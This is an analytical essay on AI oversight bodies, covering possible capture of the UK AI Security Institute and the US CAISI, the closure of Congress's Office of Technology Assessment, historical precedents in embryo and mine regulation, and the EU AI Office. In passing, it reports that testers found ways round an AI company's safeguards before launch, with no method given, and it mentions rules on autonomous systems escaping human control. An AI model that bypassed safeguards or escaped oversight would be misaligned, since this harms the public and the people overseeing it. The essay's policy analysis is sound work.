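Some of the British institute's senior staff came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. If the institute had refused to hire such people, it would have had trouble finding anyone who knew how frontier models work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. People who accept a pay cut are presumably not there mainly for the money, though a few years at the institute might raise their later pay at a company.

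No public evidence links the arrival or departure of any of the agency's staff to a softened finding, so the claim that it has been captured through hiring is unsupported. Capture through a shared outlook is more likely, since many of the testers trained in the same field as the developers whose models they test, and know the same people. But that outlook could as easily make the testers more worried about AI as less, because much of the alarm about frontier models comes from inside the industry.

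The AI Security Institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill is much better documented. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made the institute's work possible, but that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, another relationship it might not want to damage.

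The institute's dependence gives companies an opportunity to influence it but doesn't show that they have. The institute leaves company names out of its most sensitive comparisons, which looks like the caution one would expect from a dependent body. But this may have been a condition of access from the start, in which case the institute's behavior hasn't changed. The institute also named OpenAI when it published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra during the autumn interruption, at a time when it needed support.

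A critic could test the charge by comparing the institute's reports on open-weight models, which it needs nobody's permission to study, with its reports on closed models that have similar faults. If it described the closed models more gently, or took longer to publish on them, that would be good evidence that dependence on the companies affects its work. Capture by the companies is plausible but has not been shown, and showing it would also require evidence that a company had caused the difference.

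The charge that the British government captured the institute is unsupported. It rests mainly on a 2025 change that dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. AI companies may have welcomed the change, but there is no evidence that a company asked for it or that the minister responsible was protecting anyone.

### CAISI and the White House

CAISI's oldest formal link with industry is a consortium that the Commerce Department launched in February 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, to help develop guidelines for safe AI. It had more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as universities and civil society groups. A company with a large policy team can send people to more meetings than a small charity can, so the consortium gave big developers a chance to shape the guidance. To show capture, somebody would need to compare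 drafts from before and after the companies commented, and find changes that weakened the guidance for no good technical reason.

OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A company might make this request because it wants a friendly and harmless overseer, a motive Olney would have recognized. But it might also value competent testing or prefer dealing with one federal tester rather than many state regulators.

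There is better evidence of White House influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that in about April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions.

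On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Their account fits the October report, though neither names the staff involved.

The informality is itself a problem. A formal transfer would leave an order, a named superior and probably a budget line, so Congress could ask who had approved or blocked a report. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official can approve or block one by telephone while the Commerce Department remains responsible on paper.

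Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise the centre's work and alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argued that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets only $10 million a year and has had no permanent director for months. Both sides could be right, because a small agency with a powerful patron may have more readers for its reports but less freedom in writing them.

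The June executive order gives another official similarly unchecked power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models need special review and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. The Federation wants research centres that work under contract to the government, such as MITRE, to do the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. That would close off one way for companies to influence the assessments, but it would do much less against pressure from the government, which would be paying for the work.

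By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case against the White House is the strongest considered here, but it is incomplete. Officials including Cairncross shifted the centre's work by imposing the June pause in publishing, but whether that shift went against the public interest is disputed. Security is a reasonable ground for keeping some results secret, though it doesn't justify the reported end of propaganda tests on Chinese models. Nobody has established who decided to end those tests or why.

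The evidence therefore shows that the White House controls CAISI, and capture by the White House is plausible. The case for capture would be stronger if the pause outlasted its security rationale, or if a leaked draft showed that officials had removed a finding because it embarrassed them. Capture by AI companies acting through the White House is unsupported so far. The critics were describing what might happen, and in June the same administration blocked Anthropic's foreign customers from using two of the company's models, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting the industry.

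## How such bodies stall or are closed

An oversight body can fail without anyone capturing it. The officials it writes for may no longer have a reason to read its reports. It can run short of money or staff, lose its director, or get a new purpose whenever the government changes. The people who created it can also abolish it. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. More money won't help if nobody wants the body's reports, and without a director to decide what to study next, it won't benefit from a bigger audience.

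Closure is the easiest outcome to notice, and it isn't always a failure. When the NIH closed its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 2019, the FDA was already judging the safety of gene therapy. A stall is harder to see from outside because the body's website can look much the same for years.

### Why advice is cheap to cut

Closing a body that only studies and advises meets less immediate resistance because it doesn't delay permits or stop payments. It prevents future reports, and nobody knows which of those they would have needed. By contrast, if Congress stopped funding the Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers couldn't get new aircraft certified and would quickly lobby to restore the money. If NIH stopped paying grants, universities would have to lay off researchers.

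Any savings from its work are also spread thinly. If OTA's study of the Social Security Administration's computers saved $300 million, which would fit Keiper's account, that came to a little over a dollar for each American. That is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist, whereas an official whose project was criticised in a study knows exactly how it harmed him.

Some advisory bodies, including the Chemical Safety Board and CAISI, have found defenders among the companies they study. This support helps when a budget is under threat, but a body that owes its survival to those companies has a reason to keep them happy.

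### How Congress closed OTA

OTA was in some trouble before the 1994 election, which people usually blame for its end. The 1992 elections brought in a large and aggressive group of new Republicans, and in 1993 a handful of conservatives tried and failed to end OTA's funding. John Gibbons, OTA's director since 1979, left that January to become President Clinton's science adviser. His successor, Roger Herdman, told Keiper that board members had warned him to expect tighter budgets and to get reports out faster. Herdman reorganised the programmes and cut the number of managers.

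In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. They cut committee staff first, then looked for savings in the agencies that supported the committees, including the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service, the House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board in the new Congress, so only the senators' half of the board was filled. OTA's claim to neutrality had rested on a board drawn from both parties and both chambers.

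Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, argued that there was "serious duplication" among the support agencies. He called OTA's staff "good, solid professionals" but said that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do whatever was essential. Other critics repeated the old complaint that reports came too late. Keiper traces another argument to Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, who thought members should talk to scientists directly, without a middleman. That works for a member who already knows which scientists to call, but on a disputed question, a member who calls one scientist may hear only one side and has little way to tell whether it is right.

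OTA had a few defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of its money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported it because it would save money and keep the function. In the Senate, the Democrat Daniel Inouye praised GAO but described its staff as "auditors and accountants, not scientists". He also pointed out that the agencies supposed to take over OTA's work were facing cuts too.

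Sources conflict on whether the House adopted Houghton's plan. The Congressional Research Service's history says that the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a 1995 Senate Appropriations Committee report that says the House had adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions to the Research Service. The committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would substantially harm the Research Service. The committee's account is probably right, because the senators were working from the House's bill. Either way, the transfer did not happen. Congress provided $3.6 million for an "orderly closure", and OTA shut on 29 September 1995.

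Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved roughly $20 million a year, about 1% of Congress's spending on itself and one dollar in every 75,000 of the federal budget.

### Economy, partisanship or too few friends

The drive to save money explains when OTA was closed. The new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first, and closing a whole agency showed this better than trimming several. But saving money doesn't explain why they chose OTA, or why they rejected a plan that would have cut its budget by a third and kept the work going. The closure didn't earn much praise either. Bimber observed that the press tended to treat it either as short-sighted or as the end of a congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

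Partisanship is a more plausible explanation for OTA's closure. Many Republicans still resented its reports on missile defence. Keiper writes that many of the party's leaders thought the agency too liberal to keep funding, though they rarely admitted it in public. But OTA had survived Republican control of the Senate from 1981 to 1987, during the worst of the quarrel over missile defence, and two of its most useful defenders in 1995 were Republicans. Democrats did not bring it back when they regained Congress. In 2007 the Democratic-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee decided against creating a separate office "owing to budget constraints".

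Between 1984 and 1995, the members of Congress who knew the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost their power to protect it. OTA worked mostly for committee chairs, and the 1994 election replaced every chair in the House and brought in a very large class of new members with no ties to the office. Congress kept the Congressional Research Service, whose absence every congressional office would have noticed within a week. The Service answers questions from any member, and by the early 2000s it was answering about half a million a year.

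Erica Goldman similarly argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. She draws on research which found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker needs), and that improving one of these usually harms the others. In her view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient. "Never" seems too strong, given the use Congress made of the Social Security study, but OTA was salient to hardly anyone beyond a few committees.

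The lack of a constituency is therefore probably the best explanation of why Congress picked OTA. That same year, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that studies how federal agencies work and recommends improvements. This supports the explanation, because the Conference's subject gave partisans much less to resent than missile defence did. Still, one election brought in the budget-cutters, the people with grudges and the newcomers, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

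### The substitutes and the attempts at revival

Congress at first ordered more studies from the National Academies, but soon went back to ordering about as many as before. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and GAO chose biometrics, which identifies people by features such as fingerprints. It consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002. In 2004 it published another, on cybersecurity, although Congress had given it no money for one. The House then rejected an amendment that would have added $30 million for a proper centre. For 2008 Congress agreed on $2.5 million for this work, compared with the $21.3 million it had given OTA in 1995.

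GAO greatly expanded its effort in 2019, when it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's direction. The team had 49 people, and GAO planned to increase that to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. But the team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides on topics such as cost estimation, so it is not a full replacement for OTA. The American Action Forum, a policy group, complained that GAO's reports offered few policy options, though options had been a weak part of many OTA reports too.

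A new office's readers might also have no time for its work. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question at Congress's request, reported in 2019 that Congress had 38% fewer committee staff in 2015 than in 1981. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and adding a small office to help Congress use scientific advice, but it did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that it was hard to ignore 25 years of choosing not to bring OTA back. He doubted there was enough support to sustain a new one.

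Supporters came fairly close that same year, when the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. On 29 October 2026, Mark Takano, a Democrat, and four other representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that Congress had only about two months left to pass the bill, which specified no funding. Similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses.

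The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the complaint that OTA was slow and could give ordinary members a reason to value the office. Even members with technical knowledge might use it. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, says he can evaluate energy technologies himself but would not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives. The staffing plan is less promising, because the office could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year, and many of them would leave at about the time they had learned how Congress works.

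The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 19 November, points out that Congress could restart OTA under the 1972 statute just by funding it. The signatories disagree about how to govern new technology but want Congress to have its own experts. They ask for $20 million, possibly as early as the spending bill due in December, and would update the statute at the same time. That is more than three times the most recent request, which Will puts at $6 million, but less than half of OTA's last full budget in today's money. Congress revived the Administrative Conference the same way in 2009, with an appropriation of $1.5 million, fourteen years after defunding it.

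### The American AI institute loses its leaders

The Commerce Department, not Congress, set up the US AI Safety Institute, announcing it in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors in foreign systems.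 Much of this was close to what the institute already did, so its testing changed less than the new name suggests.

Lutnick also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This could conflict with its testing work. If its tests showed that an American model was dangerous, a foreign government could use the results to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose.

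In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. He was out after four days, according to Representative Khanna's August letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. In Commerce's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead. The accounts differ on whether Burns had really started, but Commerce's does not contradict the reported reason for his removal, since the department said only that it wanted a change of direction.

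Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, only on 30 June, became acting head. On 8 November, almost sixteen weeks after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director. If Fall's appointment was always temporary, the centre had by then gone about half a year without a permanent director.

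By November the centre also had another new name, CAISSI, and closer ties to the White House. Reuters reports that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal work on the technology. The centre's staff could reasonably have been unsure whose instructions mattered most. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

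The centre also has little funding. The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), confirms the $10 million, as part of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. But the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives the amount as "up to" $10 million, so the centre may have received less.

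The British figure is less certain, and varies with the exchange rate and with what counts as the institute's spending. A ratio of one to eight implies a budget of about $80 million, while Winter and Bullock's estimate of a tenfold difference implies about $100 million. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. Most of the leading companies it deals with are American.

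CAISI has therefore stalled in part. It is short of money and has lost its leadership, but it still has testing agreements with companies and kept publishing assessments of Chinese models after the White House halted its reports on American ones. Its audience may even have become more powerful as its officials moved closer to the president. The lack of a permanent director matters most when something goes wrong, because an acting head who also runs a whole measurement agency has less time to defend the centre's budget or resist an instruction to suppress a finding.

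### A quieter stall in Britain

The British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise it on the use of data and AI. Ministers said they intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, but they never did.

The centre still produced some useful knowledge. Its 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions recommended that public bodies disclose when they use algorithms in important decisions about people. The government later created a standard for such disclosures and required central departments to follow it.

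Because the centre had no statute, ministers could change it without asking Parliament. In September 2023 they disbanded its board of outside advisers, who had been best placed to disagree with ministers in public, and few people noticed. In February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then a team inside the science and technology department. There may have been sensible reasons for these changes, since a team inside a department can find it easier to get civil servants to use its advice. The AI Security Institute, in the same department, still lacks the statutory footing that ministers promised it.

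## What happens when enforcement powers arrive

When a law brings enforcement powers, an advisory body's earlier work may or may not reach the people who enforce it. Lawmakers can give the powers to the body itself, which keeps its staff and files. They can create a separate regulator that relies on the body for evidence, much as American transport regulators rely on crash investigators. Or enforcers can bypass the body by using another law and their own staff, in which case much of what it learned may go unused.

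Setting up an oversight agency early is worthwhile only if the eventual enforcers can draw on its work. Two older bodies, one for embryo research and one for mines, were set up before enforcement powers existed in their fields. The full transition to enforcement took about six years for embryo research and about sixty for mines.

### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1984 a British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended creating an authority to license fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It also recommended a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Ministers did not legislate. The following February, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped all embryo research. The bill ran out of time, but scientists could see that a similar one might pass.

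In March 1985 the publicly funded Medical Research Council and a professional body, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which was therefore only partly a public body. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it, and its members included lay people as well as doctors and scientists. They visited fertility clinics and laboratories, approved those that followed the authority's guidelines, and published annual reports. A clinic could ignore the authority without breaking any law. In the late 1980s the authority clashed with Ian Craft, a prominent London fertility doctor, over its limit on how many eggs or embryos a doctor should transfer to a woman at once.

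Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a statutory authority took over licensing in August 1991. Creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence became a crime. The new authority didn't have to find the clinics or work out how to inspect them. Its voluntary predecessor had normally allowed doctors to transfer three eggs or embryos, and four in exceptional cases. The new authority's first code of practice allowed three, which is fairly direct evidence that it built on the earlier rules. The 14-day limit also became law, but the voluntary authority deserves little credit for that because Warnock's committee had proposed it first.

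The voluntary years may have affected the vote as well. On 19 April 1990 a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported in *Nature* the first pregnancies from embryos tested for sex, a technique that could help families avoid inherited diseases that mainly affect boys. Powell's bill would have banned the work behind that result. Four days after the report, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. But researchers and patients had also campaigned for years, and a general election had taken place since Powell's bill, so nobody can say how many votes the authority's existence changed.

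A critic could argue that the voluntary authority let ministers put off a law for six years, though its members don't seem to have wanted that. In 1989 they renamed it the Interim Licensing Authority, which made it fairly clear that they meant it to be temporary. The subject also divided both main parties, which gave ministers another reason to delay.

The handover went well partly because the clinics wanted a law, since a licence from Parliament would protect them from another bill like Powell's. AI developers have much less reason to welcome a statutory regulator, because a majority of MPs has never voted to ban their work.

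### Coal mines in the United States

Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after a series of mine explosions, including one at Monongah, West Virginia, that killed 362 people. The founding law expressly denied the bureau any right to inspect or supervise mines, so it did research and trained rescue crews. It tested explosives and built an experimental mine near Pittsburgh, where it set off coal dust to convince sceptical mine owners that dust could explode without gas. It also showed that spreading crushed limestone over the dust could stop an explosion from travelling.

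Its powers came in steps, usually after a disaster. From 1941 its inspectors could enter coal mines but could not make the owners change anything. They repeatedly warned about coal dust at the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois, where an explosion killed 111 men in March 1947. In 1952, after another Illinois explosion killed 119, Congress let inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. Fines for ordinary safety violations came with a much stronger law in 1969. Federal figures for coal mining show what happened to deaths over this period:

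| Year | Federal powers at the time | Miners killed | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Research only | 2,821 | 3.9 |
| 1940 | Research only | 1,388 | 2.6 |
| 1952 | Entry and inspection | 548 | 1.4 |
| 1969 | Orders to leave dangerous mines | 203 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | Fines and frequent inspections | 133 | 0.5 |

Taken at face value, these figures don't fully support either side of the argument. The death rate fell by a third while the bureau had no powers, and nearly halved while it could inspect but not give orders. It did not fall in the 17 years after inspectors got their first real power over owners. Then it fell by about two-thirds within eleven years of the 1969 law.

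But mining changed too much for the table to show what caused what. Surface mines, which have no roof to collapse, produced a growing share of the coal. Machines replaced men at the coal face, and steel bolts replaced timber as roof supports. The number of days miners worked also varied widely from year to year, so deaths per miner is a poor measure of the danger per hour underground. A single disaster can also distort a year's rate. In 1968, an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men and helped push the rate to 2.3.

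The 1952 law was weak, which probably explains some of the flat period. It exempted small mines and concentrated on explosions and other disasters, whereas falling roofs killed more miners, usually one or two at a time. The figures are therefore consistent with the view that weak enforcement aimed at the wrong hazard achieves little, but they can't prove it, and they don't show that enforcement is useless.

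The text of the laws gives better evidence that early knowledge was useful. The 1952 law required mine owners to spread rock dust until at least 65% of the dust in a mine could not burn. This standard came from research by the bureau, which had worked out the remedy decades before anyone could require it.

Researchers had based the 65% standard on the fairly coarse dust of mines in the 1920s, but later machines produced finer dust that explodes more easily. The standard remained in force in many tunnels until 2010, when federal regulators raised it to 80% after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A law that fixed a danger threshold for AI models would have a similar problem much sooner, since some of the British institute's figures went out of date within months.

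The bureau soon lost its enforcement powers. They conflicted with its other job of helping the industry produce more, so in 1973 the interior secretary moved enforcement to a separate agency. Congress later moved that agency to the Labor Department. The bureau went back to research until Congress closed it, within months of closing OTA.

### Britain's promised law

British ministers have promised legal powers over frontier AI several times since 2024. In its manifesto that year, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on the rules.

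The government also promised to put the AI institute on a statutory footing, which according to SCL was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Such a statute could protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but give it no power over companies. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules, seems to read more into the promise than ministers meant. It treats the promise as a commitment to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one, and builds on that to propose a regulator.

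The plan for a bill then faded. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under this approach a medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator checks a lending system, but neither is responsible for the general-purpose model underneath. In April 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, gave much the same answer when asked about requiring independent safety assessments. He said the institute's job was to build an evidence base for government decisions (Parallel Parliament).

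In June a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested the models before launch (Parallel Parliament). Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws before release, and a safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop most people. But if the peer's account is right, Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

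By the autumn the government was more willing to legislate, at least about cyber security. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The Cabinet Office announced the same day that ministers would explore changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, and cases where autonomous systems escape human control.

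The amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would come later, so much of the clause's practical effect depends on rules not yet written. The clause would reach AI developers indirectly. According to Smith, who opposes it, a developer could count as a critical supplier and fall within the bill if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith also complains, fairly for a power this broad, that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament had about one day to examine it.

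In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described ministers that month as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps, and an advisory institute could help with some of them much more than others. Definitions of acceptable risk, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and safety evidence before release all depend on measurements of the kind the AI Security Institute already makes. Access to models, compulsory incident reports and the power to halt a launch mainly need a law. Controls on how companies use unreleased models internally and safeguards for open-weight releases, which nobody can withdraw, need both measurements and a law. The last two gaps, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, could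 be closed without the institute.

The committee also thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable. The institute cannot settle that question, because its tests can measure how much help a model gives a novice with a virus but not how much help is acceptable.

### The government's case against compulsory testing

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on the BBC. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. He argued that no single country could pass an effective law because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also argued that Britain might lose access to the models if it tried. EconoTimes'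 *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he preferred to rely on the existing regulators of each industry.

Britain can't control how a company trains a model in California, or stop a Chinese developer from posting one online, so the first argument is partly right. The committee agrees that most leading developers are beyond British jurisdiction. It is starting an inquiry into a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. But Britain can regulate the AI that companies sell to its hospitals and banks, as it already does with foreign medicines and aircraft.

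Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, offers some evidence on the second argument. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Other European rules, such as those on digital markets, probably account for some of the difference between Britain and the EU. But even if the EU's AI Act caused all of it, a similar law might lead companies to delay or withhold only four more releases in every hundred in Britain. That seems tolerable, unless the four are the most capable models, which hospitals and banks may need in order to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

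Britain has also lost access without passing any AI law. American export controls interrupted it in June 2026, and the White House shut out the institute's testers in September. In July another committee of MPs warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from key technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)). Avoiding a law therefore does not guarantee access, but passing one could give a company or the White House another reason to withhold a model.

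Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds was rejecting compulsory tests before release. His argument is strongest against these tests because they could delay a launch. It is much weaker against incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which would not delay a launch. The government's formal reply to the committee, due within two months of the report, may distinguish between these proposals more carefully than Reynolds could in a television interview.

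### Whether the British institute should become the regulator

People who want British legislation disagree about who should enforce it. ControlAI wants to make the AI Security Institute an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would be faster than setting up a new regulator, because the institute already has staff, test software and three years of experience. A new regulator would also have to compete with it for the same few people.

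The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, instead wants a new oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. The institute would be a poor fit for overseeing these areas. Its testers know a great deal about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but bias is no longer part of its remit, and helping someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm requires different expertise.

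The Tony Blair Institute thinks a separate regulator for frontier models may eventually be needed. It says that because safety standards are still immature, there is debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. Such powers would be quick to create, and the October clause does something similar. But interim arrangements tend to last, and a minister deciding whether to punish an American company will also be thinking about trade talks with Washington.

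The main argument for separating the institute from the regulator is that companies will be franker with a tester who can't punish them. This is plausible, but if the institute must pass serious findings to the regulator, a developer knows that whatever it shows the institute may lead to a penalty. Letting the institute keep findings to itself would deprive the regulator of the knowledge it was supposed to draw on. Any arrangement therefore has to give up some frankness or some of the regulator's access to information. Parliament could, for instance, require the institute to report dangerous abilities but let it keep a developer's candid explanations private.

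The Bureau of Mines' experience is another reason for separation, since its helpful relationship with the industry conflicted with policing it. The British institute improves AI companies' products for free and belongs to a government that wants their investment, though it doesn't promote the companies. A separate regulator seems better, provided the institute gets a legal right to see models. Otherwise, the regulator would depend on evidence that the companies it regulates could withhold.

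### The European AI Office

The European Union combined the two functions from the start. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, was set up in 2024 to carry out the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

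The office spent much of its time before enforcement turning these general duties into something a company could follow. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while others must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The office told signatories that during the first year it would help those acting in good faith and not treat every unfinished commitment as a breach.

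Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through outside experts, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The threat of a fine is more believable than NIH's threat because the Commission can also choose a smaller amount.

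Four months is too short to judge these powers by the number of fines. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before August 2025. A better early test would be whether the office asks companies for the evidence they were meant to prepare under the code, and whether it can tell when that evidence is poor.

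The handover should be easy, since the people who prepared the guidance work in the office that enforces it. But this arrangement also gave companies a year to influence how their future enforcer interpreted the law. The European case is only weak evidence for building an agency early, because legislators created the office and the rules together. Its staff knew which powers were coming and when, while staff at the British institute have never known this.

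### American enforcers who bypassed the testers

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and said it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive from the United States, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare, a national security law website, reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July, and called the result a licensing system in practice.

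The administration therefore had an enforcement power over frontier AI through export controls, without any new AI law. Export controls are a clumsy tool for this purpose because they govern who may have a product and include no test of whether its safeguards work. An official can use them to keep a model from a British hospital, but they offer no obvious way to make a developer repair a flaw for American users. In practice, though, a company that has just lost its foreign customers will probably consider almost any request from officials.

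CAISI's role is unclear. It is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so officials could have used its test results in private. But because the White House had just halted the centre's public reports, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on its evidence, on other intelligence or on neither. The review framework is also secret, so developers have little idea what finding would lead to the next withdrawal.

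American state laws are more conventional. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

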